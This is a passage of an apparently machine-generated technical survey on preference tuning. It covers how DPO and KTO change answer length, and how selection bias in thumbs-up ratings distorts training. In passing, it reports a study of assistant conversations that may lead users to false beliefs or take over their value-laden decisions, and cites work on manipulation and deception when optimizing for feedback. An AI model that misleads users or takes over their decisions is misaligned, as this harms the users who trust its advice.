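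But part of this pattern follows from the definition of the log-ratio. When a tuned model writes an answer, its expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence between its predictions and the reference model's, and a KL divergence is never negative. The total therefore tends to rise as the answer continues, even if the model has no bias towards longer answers. At an average of 0.02 per token, its 100-token answers would have a log-ratio of about 2 and its 300-token answers about 6, as in the example above. For answers the model did not write, the average can be negative, so the total may not rise with length.

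The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the model was exploiting a reward for length. Standard DPO also trains on a fixed set of answers, so it cannot reward the model for its own long answers, as reinforcement learning can. The problem is that the loss never measures the model's own answers, so nothing checks them if tuning happens to make them longer. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training.

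### Removing the sum

Lu and colleagues tested their own diagnosis with SamPO, a variant of DPO that computes the margin from an equal number of randomly chosen tokens in each answer. If the sum over tokens causes lengthening, SamPO should prevent it even when the data stay the same. They tuned two models on UltraFeedback, in which preferred answers are longer on average, and Pythia on HH and TL;DR. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens from Lu and colleagues:

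| Model and data | Before tuning | After DPO | After SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | 339 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 375 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH | – | 250 | 113 |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | – | 54 | 70 |

The HH results support the diagnosis most strongly. DPO's answers were more than three times as long as the average preferred answer, well beyond what the formula predicts from a 3.9-token gap at any $\beta$ that Park and colleagues used. SamPO cut the length by more than half. On TL;DR, however, SamPO produced longer summaries than DPO.

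With Tulu, SamPO removed only 33 of the 110 tokens that DPO had added, or 30%. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log-ratios and then multiplying by the mean length of the two answers, which reduced the average answer to 283 tokens and removed 81% of the growth. Both changes stop the longer answer from contributing more terms than the shorter one, but their results differ so much that it is hard to say what share of the lengthening came from summing the log-ratios.

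Ordinary DPO, using the same data and loss as for Tulu, did not lengthen Llama's answers at all. Lu and colleagues think Llama's earlier training, which already included preference tuning, made its answer length stable. They did not test this explanation, but the result shows that DPO's loss does not lengthen answers in every model.

Lu and colleagues also split UltraFeedback by length. They trained Tulu on 27,000 pairs in which the winner was always longer, and separately on 27,000 in which it was always shorter. The average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 after training on longer winners and 40.6 after training on shorter ones. The score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 37.9 to 6.0. With SamPO, the average for shorter winners recovered to 49.7.

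They attribute the collapse to underestimated rewards for short winners. Another possible reason is that every loser in that subset was the longer answer and so contributed more terms to the gradient than the winner did. Training may therefore have mostly lowered the answers' probabilities. In either case, the sum did damage here through pairs whose labels favoured the shorter answer. The experiments support the view that the sum affects how strongly DPO responds to a length gap, but not that it constantly pulls models towards longer answers.

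### When answers get shorter

Two studies from late 2026 show that DPO shortened answers. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* tried to make a small Chinese model's writing less formulaic, using a larger language model as the judge. The judge preferred the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs it labelled consistently. The small model's median answer length fell from 237 characters to 151 after training on 89 pairs, and to 75 after longer training on 240 pairs.

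Balancing lengths across the dataset did not prevent the shortening. Training on 90 pairs whose answers differed by at most 30 characters still reduced the median output to 121 or 170 characters (the study gives both figures). The study attributes this to style, since conversational Chinese tends to be brief and a model that learns the style also learns brevity. This fits the analysis by Moya and colleagues. Pairs of nearly equal length contain little information about length, so the model can learn a preferred style and the length that goes with it. The judge also still favoured brevity, picking the shorter answer 62% of the time in pairs this close in length.

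In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) used preference tuning to help a model recall facts it had learned from a collection of stories. The preferred answers were reference answers, which averaged 61 words for multiple-choice questions and 73 for open ones. The rejected answers came from the model and averaged 135 and 254 words respectively. At least 98% of the rejected answers were longer than the preferred ones.

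But a language-model judge found that about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the preferred ones only in style. Ordinary DPO pushed these down too. Yamamoto and Kawahara's method instead reverses those pairs, so that the rejected answer counts as the winner. It gives each reversed pair half the weight of the others. Since there are twice as many of them, the push towards the reference answers' style should cancel at the start of training. The table gives their results on multiple-choice questions:

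| Training | Mean words | Median words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 28 | 11 | 56.2% |
| DPO | 15 | 5 | 54.6% |
| DPO, doubled learning rate | 223 | 35 | 47.0% |
| SamPO | 2 | 2 | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO, best checkpoint | 200 | 140 | 59.2% |
| Style-debiased DPO, end of training | 382 | 150 | 58.0% |

Ordinary DPO shortened the answers, as the data would suggest, but this took them further from the length of the preferred answers, which averaged 61 words for this type of question. The model's answers went from 28 words to 15. SamPO reduced almost every answer to two words, "Answer" and a letter. SamPO therefore produced shorter answers than DPO both here, where preferred answers were shorter than rejected ones, and on HH, where they were longer.

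Doubling the learning rate, with the same data and loss, made answers longer instead of shorter. The average answer grew to 223 words, but only 64% of answers had a usable format, so the growth probably came from a breakdown rather than a learned preference for length.

Style-debiased DPO also overshot, even though its design should have cancelled the length gap. The cancellation holds only on average and only at the first step, and it assumes that style contributes equally to every pair. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that the sum over tokens breaks this assumption, because the rejected answers vary widely in length. Some of the extra text was useful, since the model recalled parts of the story before answering and became more accurate. By the end of training, however, 14% of its answers exceeded 1,000 words, often because it repeated one sentence.

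An early version of the method failed completely because the model lost the ability to stop. A model ends an answer by producing a special stop token. Most pairs were reversed, so training lowered the probability of the reference answers, including the stop token at the end of each one. The model repeated itself up to the length limit until Yamamoto and Kawahara removed that token from the calculation. This failure helps explain how length can change so quickly, since even a modest change in the probability of stopping can matter. If a model stops with probability 1/80 after each token, its answers average 80 tokens, and halving that probability doubles the average.

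A few very long answers can also obscure the typical change in length. In a second experiment, on facts that change over time, preferred answers averaged 3 words and rejected ones 7 to 14, depending on the model. DPO cut the average answer from 7 words to 3 in one model and from 10 to 3 in another. In a third model, the median fell from 4 words to 3, but the average rose from 6 to 40 because 1.9% of the answers exceeded 1,000 words.

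### What decides the direction

The best predictor of whether answers grow or shrink is whether winners in the training pairs are longer or shorter than losers. Typical answers grew on HH, TL;DR and, for Tulu, UltraFeedback, where winners were longer. They shrank in the Chinese essays and in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments at the lower learning rate, where winners were usually shorter. A loss that always favoured longer answers could not produce both patterns. According to the Chinese study, other features also matter, since a preferred style can bring its usual length with it even when the pairs are closely matched.

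The size of the gap is a poor guide to how far length will move. DPO learns from the difference between two answers and has no target length, so a model's answers can become much longer or much shorter than the preferred ones. A smaller $\beta$ allows more movement, and summing log-probabilities over tokens often adds to it, but Llama's unchanged length shows that the starting model also matters. Over-training can reverse the direction. A developer can measure the gap before training, but also needs to check the mean and median length of the model's own answers during training.

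## Which users rate, and which answers they rate

Selection bias is a separate problem from length drift. Its size depends on which users click a rating, when in a conversation they click, and what they thought of the answer.

### How a rating comes to exist

To leave a rating, a user has to notice the button, have an opinion strong enough to express and take the trouble to click. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 78 who had not given feedback through ChatGPT's interface, 34.6% did not know that they could, which was the most common reason. Whether users notice the option also depends on the interface's design. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes how eBay collected ratings of machine-translated product titles using five stars that appeared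 only when a shopper moved the mouse over the title.

Users react to answers in their follow-up prompts much more often than they rate them. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the Google developers' follow-up prompts. About 7% of all turns carried a negative reaction to the previous answer and 1% a positive one, while only 0.6% received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier matched human labels in only three cases out of four, so the shares of reactions are approximate, but developers clearly had opinions that they did not record as ratings. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. They also suggest that negative prompts were much more common because developers often have to write again after a poor answer but can carry on working after a good one.

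### Three kinds of selection

Selection by user arises because some people rate often and most rate rarely or never. In the ChatGPT survey, daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs up or down, though the association was weak. Daily users presumably find the assistant useful, so a sample with too many of them may overstate satisfaction. Linero, Bradley and Desai (2017), in *Multi-rubric Models for Ordinal Spatial Data with Application to Online Ratings Data*, expected a similar pattern on the review site Yelp, where some people might rate every restaurant they visit and others only those they feel strongly about. Their model also allows for different standards, since one reviewer may give five stars to any inoffensive meal and another only to an exceptional one. If lenient users start to rate more often, approval rises even though the answers have not changed.

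Users are more likely to rate answers on some topics and at some moments than others. A developer might rate an answer about broken code but not one about where to eat. Users also often rate an answer before its consequences are clear. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, might lead users to false beliefs or take over decisions that depended on the users' own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users had already acted on the advice or adopted a moral judgement from it, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that a user who later regrets a decision may never return to the conversation.

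Selection by answer arises when a person rates one answer but not another on the same topic, because the one they rated was unusually good or bad. It is the hardest kind of selection to deal with, because whether the developer learns a user's opinion depends on what that opinion is.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, apply a distinction that comes from the statisticians Little and Rubin. For thumbs it can take a simple form. Let $S = 1$ if an answer satisfied the user and $S = 0$ if it did not. Let $O = 1$ if the user rated the answer and $O = 0$ otherwise. Let $C$ stand for what the developer has recorded about every answer, such as the user and the topic. Ratings are missing at random if

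$$\Pr(O = 1 \mid S, C) = \Pr(O = 1 \mid C).$$

Ratings are missing at random if, among answers with the same user and topic, satisfaction does not affect the chance of a rating. If satisfaction does affect it, the ratings are missing not at random.

The first term does not require every answer to have the same chance of a rating. Suppose an assistant gives 5,000 answers about code, 90% of which satisfy users, and 5,000 about law, 70% of which do. Users rate 1% of the code answers and 4% of the law answers, whether or not they are satisfied. The developer receives 50 ratings for code, 45 of them positive, and 200 for law, 140 of them positive. Approval among rated answers is therefore 185 out of 250, or 74%, although 80% of all answers satisfied users. Approval within each topic is still correct, so a developer who knows the topics can average 90% and 70% to get the correct 80%.

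That repair fails if dissatisfied users are more likely to rate within each topic, because the measured approval rate is then wrong for both code and law. Whether ratings are missing at random therefore depends on what the developer has recorded. Suppose irritable users rate more answers and like fewer of them. The ratings are missing at random if the developer can identify those users and satisfaction has no further effect on whether they rate, but not if the ratings are anonymous.

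### A thousand answers

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. The developer receives 8 thumbs-up (1% of 800) and 20 thumbs-down (10% of 200). The approval rate is 8 out of 28, or 29%, even though 80% of the answers satisfied the user.

A short formula gives the error for any such case. Let $q$ be the true share of satisfying answers and $a$ the approval rate among the ratings. Let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be the rating probabilities for satisfying and unsatisfying answers. Then

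$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{e_1}{e_0}.$$

The left side is the odds of a thumbs-up among the ratings, and the first term on the right is the true odds of satisfaction. In the example, the true odds are 4 to 1 and the ratio of rating probabilities is one tenth, so the observed odds are 0.4 to 1, meaning about 29% of the ratings are thumbs-up.

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A pop-up that doubled both would bring in 16 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, and approval would still be 29%. More traffic wouldn't help either, since a million answers would yield 28,000 ratings with the same approval rate. The developer can't detect the problem from the clicks, because 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down would also be expected if only 286 of the 1,000 answers had satisfied users and users had rated 2.8% of answers whether satisfied or not.

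The skew can also inflate approval. If satisfied users rate 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 1%, the same 1,000 answers produce 80 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 98%. Some buttons, such as the Love reaction that Meta has used as a training signal, collect only praise.

A third pattern appears when only users with strong feelings, positive or negative, rate answers. Suppose that 200 of the 800 satisfied users are delighted and the other 600, a majority of all users, think the answer was merely fine. If delighted and dissatisfied users each rate 10% of the time and the other 600 never do, the developer receives 20 positive and 20 negative ratings and sees 50% approval.

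### Evidence from songs, films and translations

The most direct way to measure selection is to compare people's opinions of randomly chosen items with the opinions they volunteer. Marlin and colleagues did this in 2006 with users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's personalised internet radio service. Their main analysis covered 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten songs from a set of 1,000. Each person rated ten more songs drawn at random from the set. Four- and five-star ratings were many times less common among the random songs than among the songs users had chosen to rate.

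Marlin and colleagues also estimated how likely users were to rate a song, depending on how many stars they would give it. For five stars, for example, they divided the share of all user-song pairs that had a voluntary five-star rating by the share of random songs that received five stars. The estimated probabilities for one to five stars were 1.4%, 1.1%, 2.7%, 6.3% and 22.5%. Users were therefore about 16 times as likely to have rated a song they would give five stars as one they would give a single star.

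When asked, 65% of users said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, 78% said the same of songs they hated, and only 37% of songs they felt neutral about. Users thus reported rating songs at both extremes, but the measured probabilities were high only for the songs they liked most.

Exposure probably explains much of the difference. The measured probabilities cover all 1,000 songs, including those a user had never heard, and LaunchCast used earlier ratings to choose songs that suited each listener. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (Saito, 2020) explains that selection occurs in recommender systems both because the system influences which items users encounter and because users choose which of those to rate. The first cause is weaker in chatbots because users see every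 answer to their prompts. The LaunchCast figures show that selection can be severe, but they are a poor guide to its size or direction in chatbots.

The random songs also do not correct for which users choose to rate. Participants joined by clicking a link in the player, and the analysis excluded anyone with fewer than ten earlier ratings, so it compared keen raters' ratings of songs they chose with their ratings of random songs. The survey setting probably did not change their opinions much, since in about 1,700 cases a user had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well. Marlin and colleagues consider the ratings and the survey together to be compelling evidence that ratings are missing not at random. They note that different distributions of stars do not prove this, because a richer record of users and songs might account for the difference.

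Film ratings show a similar but weaker pattern. In *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation*, Vernade and Cappé (2015) found that films with more ratings had higher average ratings, both on the recommendation site MovieLens and on Netflix. Their fitted lines show that a film with twice as many ratings scored about 0.11 stars higher in a MovieLens collection of 10 million ratings, and about 0.06 stars higher on Netflix. This could be because people tend to watch films they expect to enjoy, or because good films attract larger audiences. The data cannot separate the two explanations because viewers were not randomly assigned films.

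The eBay study shows a different weakness, which is that users' ratings may not reflect the quality of the text they are rating. Shoppers left about 148,000 ratings on 69,412 product titles translated from English to Spanish, and half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same titles, their scores had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). The experts agreed only slightly with one another, which limits how well anyone's scores could match theirs. Still, some differences were extreme. Shoppers gave one title for a packet of bean seeds an average of 1 star, and the experts gave it 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that shoppers may have been reacting to the product, its picture or the purchase as a whole.

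This problem mainly concerns what the ratings mean, rather than which titles received them. The experts judged only titles that shoppers had already rated, so the study didn't measure the unrated ones. The many five-star ratings could mean that the translations were good, that shoppers were lenient, or that satisfied shoppers were more willing to click.

### BlenderBot 3

The BlenderBot 3 ratings that Xu and colleagues studied are better evidence about chatbots, because crowdworkers also judged messages that users hadn't rated. Users liked 51,338 of about 2.7 million messages and disliked 55,798, so 48% of their ratings were likes. The crowdworkers judged 83% of the bot's messages to be good.

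Selection accounts for 15 points of that 35-point gap, since crowdworkers approved of 68% of the rated messages, 15 points below their approval of the bot's messages overall. The other 20 points come from users and crowdworkers disagreeing about the same messages. Crowdworkers approved of nearly half of the messages that users disliked.

Based on the crowdworkers' verdicts and the number of clicks, users rated roughly 6.8% of the bad messages and 3.3% of the good ones, so a bad message was about twice as likely to receive a rating. In the example of 1,000 answers, that ratio would turn 80% satisfaction into 66% approval. This error is substantial, but much smaller than with a tenfold ratio, which would lower approval to 29%.

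These probabilities depend on crowdworkers' opinions, and users know better than crowdworkers what they wanted from a conversation. The rate at which crowdworkers agreed with users also varied. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which reports the first results from the public website, found that crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. In the larger collection that Xu and colleagues studied, they agreed with 90% of likes and only about half of dislikes. The early ratings were also more favourable. Users of the larger of two models liked 4.0% of its turns and disliked about 3.0%, so about 57% of their ratings were likes.

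Different kinds of selection also biased the ratings in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. Users in adversarial conversations rated about 3.1% of the bot's messages, compared with 5.0% in other conversations. Crowdworkers judged 77% of the bot's messages good in adversarial conversations and 86% in the others. The ratings therefore under-represented these users, which made the bot look better, but users were also more likely to rate bad messages, which made it look worse. The collection includes only adults in the United States who agreed to share their data.

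### Evidence for current chatbots

There is little published evidence about more recent chatbots. Sharma and colleagues analysed a sample of 563,612 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. These ratings were much more favourable than those for BlenderBot 3, but they do not show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users were more likely to rate. If users were satisfied in 95% of all interactions, dissatisfied users must have been nearly five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. If users were satisfied in only 60%, satisfied users must have been about 2.6 times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones.

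Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations may over-represent problematic ones, and that the mix of people who rate may change over time. Improving the model could cause such a change. If complaints about basic failures become rarer, other conversations will make up a larger share of the ratings even if they don't become more common.

Profiles of the people who rate are even scarcer. In the ChatGPT survey, 76% of respondents said they had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but this is not an estimate of how many users do so, because Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had given feedback. They recruited partly through AI forums and asked potential paid respondents about feedback before inviting them. They state that their sample does not represent ChatGPT users and that figures on who submits feedback were not publicly available.

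Feedback rates also depend heavily on the unit counted. In BlenderBot 3, 31% of users left a rating, but ratings appeared in only 19% of conversations and on about 4% of messages. The few turns that Google's developers rated were in 2% of their conversations. A claim that a small percentage of chatbot users give feedback is therefore of little use without the product, period, unit and source of the number.

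Claims about the size of the resulting error also need scrutiny. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* treats missing thumbs ratings on chatbot answers as missing not at random, and cites a commercial system with 34% approval and a true quality of 83%. Those numbers come from the researchers' own earlier description of their method, and their new experiments used simulated clicks. A convincing measurement would need users' ratings of a random sample of answers, like the ratings of randomly chosen songs that Marlin and colleagues collected. None of these chatbot studies collected such ratings, so they do not establish whether satisfied or dissatisfied users of current chatbots are more likely to rate an answer.

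## What KTO learns from skewed ratings

KTO trains a language model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a skew in who clicks can affect what the model learns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for this kind of data, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used it with simulated users because companies generally receive thumbs ratings rather than comparisons between answers. KTO has two weights that let a developer compensate when one kind of click is more common than the other. They can correct a skew that is the same for every answer, but not one that varies with the user, the topic or the length of the answer. A varying skew can make answers longer even when most users want short ones.

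### How KTO turns a rating into an update

According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Ethayarajh and colleagues apply this to a rated answer by treating its log-ratio, $h_\theta(y)$, as the outcome. The reference point is the average log-ratio of the model's own answers, which is the KL divergence:

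$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big].$$

The value of a rated answer is then

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h_\theta(y))\big) & \text{if it is undesirable,} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x, y)\big],$$

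where $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of rated answers and $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label. The loss falls as desirable answers rise above the reference point and undesirable ones sink below it. The number $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. In the experiments behind prospect theory, the typical person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO sets both weights to 1 by default.

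Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean generating new answers throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it from each small batch of $m$ examples. It matches every prompt with the answer to the next prompt in the batch, and the last prompt with the first answer, then averages the log-ratios:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\Big), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1.$$

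A question about tax might therefore be paired with an answer about baking. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correct matches because those answers were often selected as clearly good or bad examples, which gives them unusually large log-ratios. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. Every example in the batch shares the same estimate, and no gradient flows through it.

For a single rated answer, training moves the parameters in the direction

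$$\pm\, \lambda_y\, \beta\, s(1-s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad s = \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(y) - z_0)\big),$$

with a plus sign for a thumbs-up and a minus sign for a thumbs-down. A thumbs-up raises the answer's probability and a thumbs-down lowers it. The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest, at one quarter, when the answer's log-ratio equals the reference point, and it shrinks towards zero as the log-ratio moves away in either direction.

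### How well KTO works

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They used three public datasets of comparisons, splitting each comparison into a desirable and an undesirable answer for KTO. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with reference answers from the data. KTO and DPO performed about equally well after supervised fine-tuning. Without it, KTO did better on all three sizes of Llama, though the difference was statistically significant only for the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models. The methods did not differ significantly on Pythia.

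In a separate test with UltraFeedback, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO. It did worse on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 31.2 to DPO's 36.5. Human judges preferred KTO's answers to the reference answers in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, and DPO's in 62.1%. But Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that KTO improved win rates on Anthropic's HH dialogues only about half as much as DPO did.

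Most of these experiments gave KTO both answers from every comparison, which real clicks would not provide. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore repeated one experiment with a single answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO with all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are almost four points, so the results are too close to rank the three models, but KTO clearly did not depend on paired answers.

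They also tested lopsided data by discarding up to 90% of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B, which left one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones. To compensate, they raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and kept $\lambda_U$ at 1. The model still matched or outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, their general rule is to choose weights so that

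$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

The rule is empirical and approximate. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on the three original datasets, but 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback. There, raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33, which the rule allows, cut the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 45.4%. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest going below the range when avoiding bad answers matters most, as in preventing toxic ones.

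This experiment is good evidence that KTO can work when one label is scarce, but Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded the answers at random. The remaining desirable answers had roughly the same mix of topics, lengths and annotators as before, so giving them extra weight could make up for the missing ones. When users choose whether to rate an answer, the missing ratings are not random. If people who like short answers rarely rate them, giving every remaining thumbs-up more weight does not make up for their missing ratings.

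### KTO and answer length

KTO seemed to resist length drift in its first experiments. When Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, DPO made answers much longer, and the models rambled or invented conversations. KTO kept the average length roughly the same. One possible reason is that DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, which shifts probability to other text, including text that never ends. With KTO, the loss on a desirable answer falls only if that answer's log-ratio rises relative to the reference point.

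Later experiments show that KTO can change length a great deal. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's tests, where almost all the rejected answers were longer than the preferred ones, KTO cut the average answer from 28 words to 2, while DPO cut it to 15. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports lengths on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. For a fine-tuned Llama model whose answers averaged 1,254 tokens, KTO reduced the average to 516 and DPO to 921. For a Llama model that had already had preference tuning and averaged 580 tokens, the two methods had almost the same effect, with KTO reducing the average to 535 and DPO to 533.

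KTO has no built-in protection against length effects, because it does not divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) write out the sum over tokens in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, for a version of KTO that labels each function in a program. The sum has two opposing effects on a long answer. Suppose tuning has added 0.1 to the log-probability of every token, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 10$. A 100-token answer has a log-ratio of 10, equal to the reference point, so its factor $s(1-s)$ is 0.25. A 300-token answer has a log-ratio of 30, which reduces its factor to 0.105, but its gradient also contains three times as many token terms, which roughly offsets the reduction.

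As with DPO, the data strongly influence the direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not analyse this, but the simplified model used earlier for DPO gives a condition for the first training step. Suppose again that tuning multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{kT}$ and rescales. Let $\mu_x$ be the average length of the reference model's answers to prompt $x$. At $k = 0$, the log-ratio of an answer changes at the rate $T - \mu_x$, and $z_0$ is zero. If the weights give the two labels equal total influence, so that $\lambda_D n_D = \lambda_U n_U$, the slope of the loss is

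$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}}{dk}\Big|_{k=0} \propto -\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{up}}\big[T - \mu_x\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{down}}\big[T - \mu_x\big]\Big),$$

where the two averages are over answers with a thumbs-up and answers with a thumbs-down. KTO therefore starts to lengthen answers if the approved ones are longer, for their prompts, than the disapproved ones. When the data consist of split comparisons, $\mu_x$ cancels and the condition is the same as for DPO, that winners are longer than losers on average.

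Yamamoto and Kawahara's result fits this condition, but one of Huang and colleagues' results does not. Preferred answers in the data for their fine-tuned model averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235, yet KTO cut the model's answers by more than half. The condition covers only the first step, and KTO can behave differently later because each answer has its own factor $s(1-s)$. If the undesirable answers fall far enough below the reference point to stop contributing, the desirable answers dominate, and training resembles supervised fine-tuning on texts much shorter than the model's own. This cannot happen in DPO, where the winner and loser of a pair always share one factor. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Arena-Hard's prompts may also call for longer answers than those in the training data.

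### Which answers the ratings push up

Ethayarajh and colleagues did not study ratings that depend on users' choices, but their gradient makes it possible to work out what such ratings do. Consider one kind of answer that an assistant gives many times. Let $e$ be the probability that a user rates it and $a$ the share of those ratings that are thumbs-up. Hold $z_0$ fixed and add up the updates from both kinds of click. The net push on the answer's log-probability, for each time the assistant gives it, is

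$$\beta\, s(1-s)\; e\,\big[\lambda_D\, a - \lambda_U\, (1-a)\big].$$

The push is upward if

$$a > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}.$$

With equal weights, KTO pushes an answer up only if more than 50% of the people who rate it approve. The push is also proportional to $e$, the share of users who rate the answer, so an answer that 4% of users rate gets four times the push of one with the same approval that 1% rate. Users who do not rate have no effect. If a product collects only praise, every rated answer gets an upward push, and the answers that people rate most often get the strongest push.

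An answer can become more likely despite a downward push if the alternatives get stronger downward pushes, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1. The threshold determines the direct effect of an answer's own ratings, but which answers become more likely depends on the difference between the pushes.

The threshold can also be expressed in terms of all users. As before, let $q$ be the share of users whom the answer satisfies, and let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be the rating probabilities of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The push is upward if

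$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D} \times \frac{e_0}{e_1}.$$

In the earlier example with 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to rate. With equal weights, KTO pushes that answer down, although it satisfied 80% of users. To get an upward push, an answer would have to satisfy more than 91%. The table shows how raising $\lambda_D$ changes this, with $\lambda_U$ fixed at 1:

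| $\lambda_D$ | Approval needed among raters | Satisfaction needed among all users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 80% |
| 3.75 | 21% | 73% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% |

The rule from Ethayarajh and colleagues gives a range of 2.5 to 3.75 for these 28 clicks. At 2.5, thumbs-up and thumbs-down have equal total weight, and the threshold is exactly the 80% average. If $e_1$ and $e_0$ are the same for every answer, equalising the total weights always puts the threshold at average satisfaction, however large the skew. KTO then pushes up answers that satisfy more users than average and pushes down the rest. The developer needs only the number of clicks of each kind, not the rating probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues created a uniform tenfold skew when they discarded 90% of desirable answers at random, so the formula predicts their success with a larger $\lambda_D$.

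The psychology behind KTO could lead a developer to adjust the weights in the wrong direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that people feel losses more strongly than gains, and suggests that a developer can give thumbs-down the larger weight. If dissatisfied users already rate ten times as often, doubling that weight, $\lambda_U$, raises the required satisfaction from 91% to 95%.

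No pair of weights can correct a skew that differs between answers. Suppose short and long answers each satisfy 80% of users, and satisfied users rate 1% of the time. Dissatisfied users rate 10% of short answers but only 4% of long ones, because many give up on long answers before they reach the buttons. A thousand short answers then produce 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, and a thousand long ones produce 8 of each. Equalising the total weights requires $\lambda_D = 1.75$, which puts the threshold at 36% approval. Long answers have 50% approval and short ones 29%, so KTO pushes long answers up and short ones down, causing length drift even though no user prefers longer answers.

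One-sided labelling errors can weaken training by distorting the share of positive labels. Nechnech and colleagues labelled functions by running tests on them, then replaced the tests with the judgments of a language model, GPT-5.4 mini. The judge agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of working ones, and the code model trained on its labels performed worse. This may be because, with equal weights, the threshold requires working functions to be labelled positive more than half the time, and these barely were. The formula depends only on the share of labels that are positive, so missing labels can do the same damage as these wrong ones.

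### Why comparisons cancel differences between prompts

DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, and each update pushes one up and the other down with equal weight, so the difficulty of the question cancels out. In KTO, a thumbs-down on a hard question pushes the answer down even if no better answer was possible. KTO's reference point does not correct for difficulty, because it measures how far training has moved the model and uses one estimate for all the prompts in a batch.

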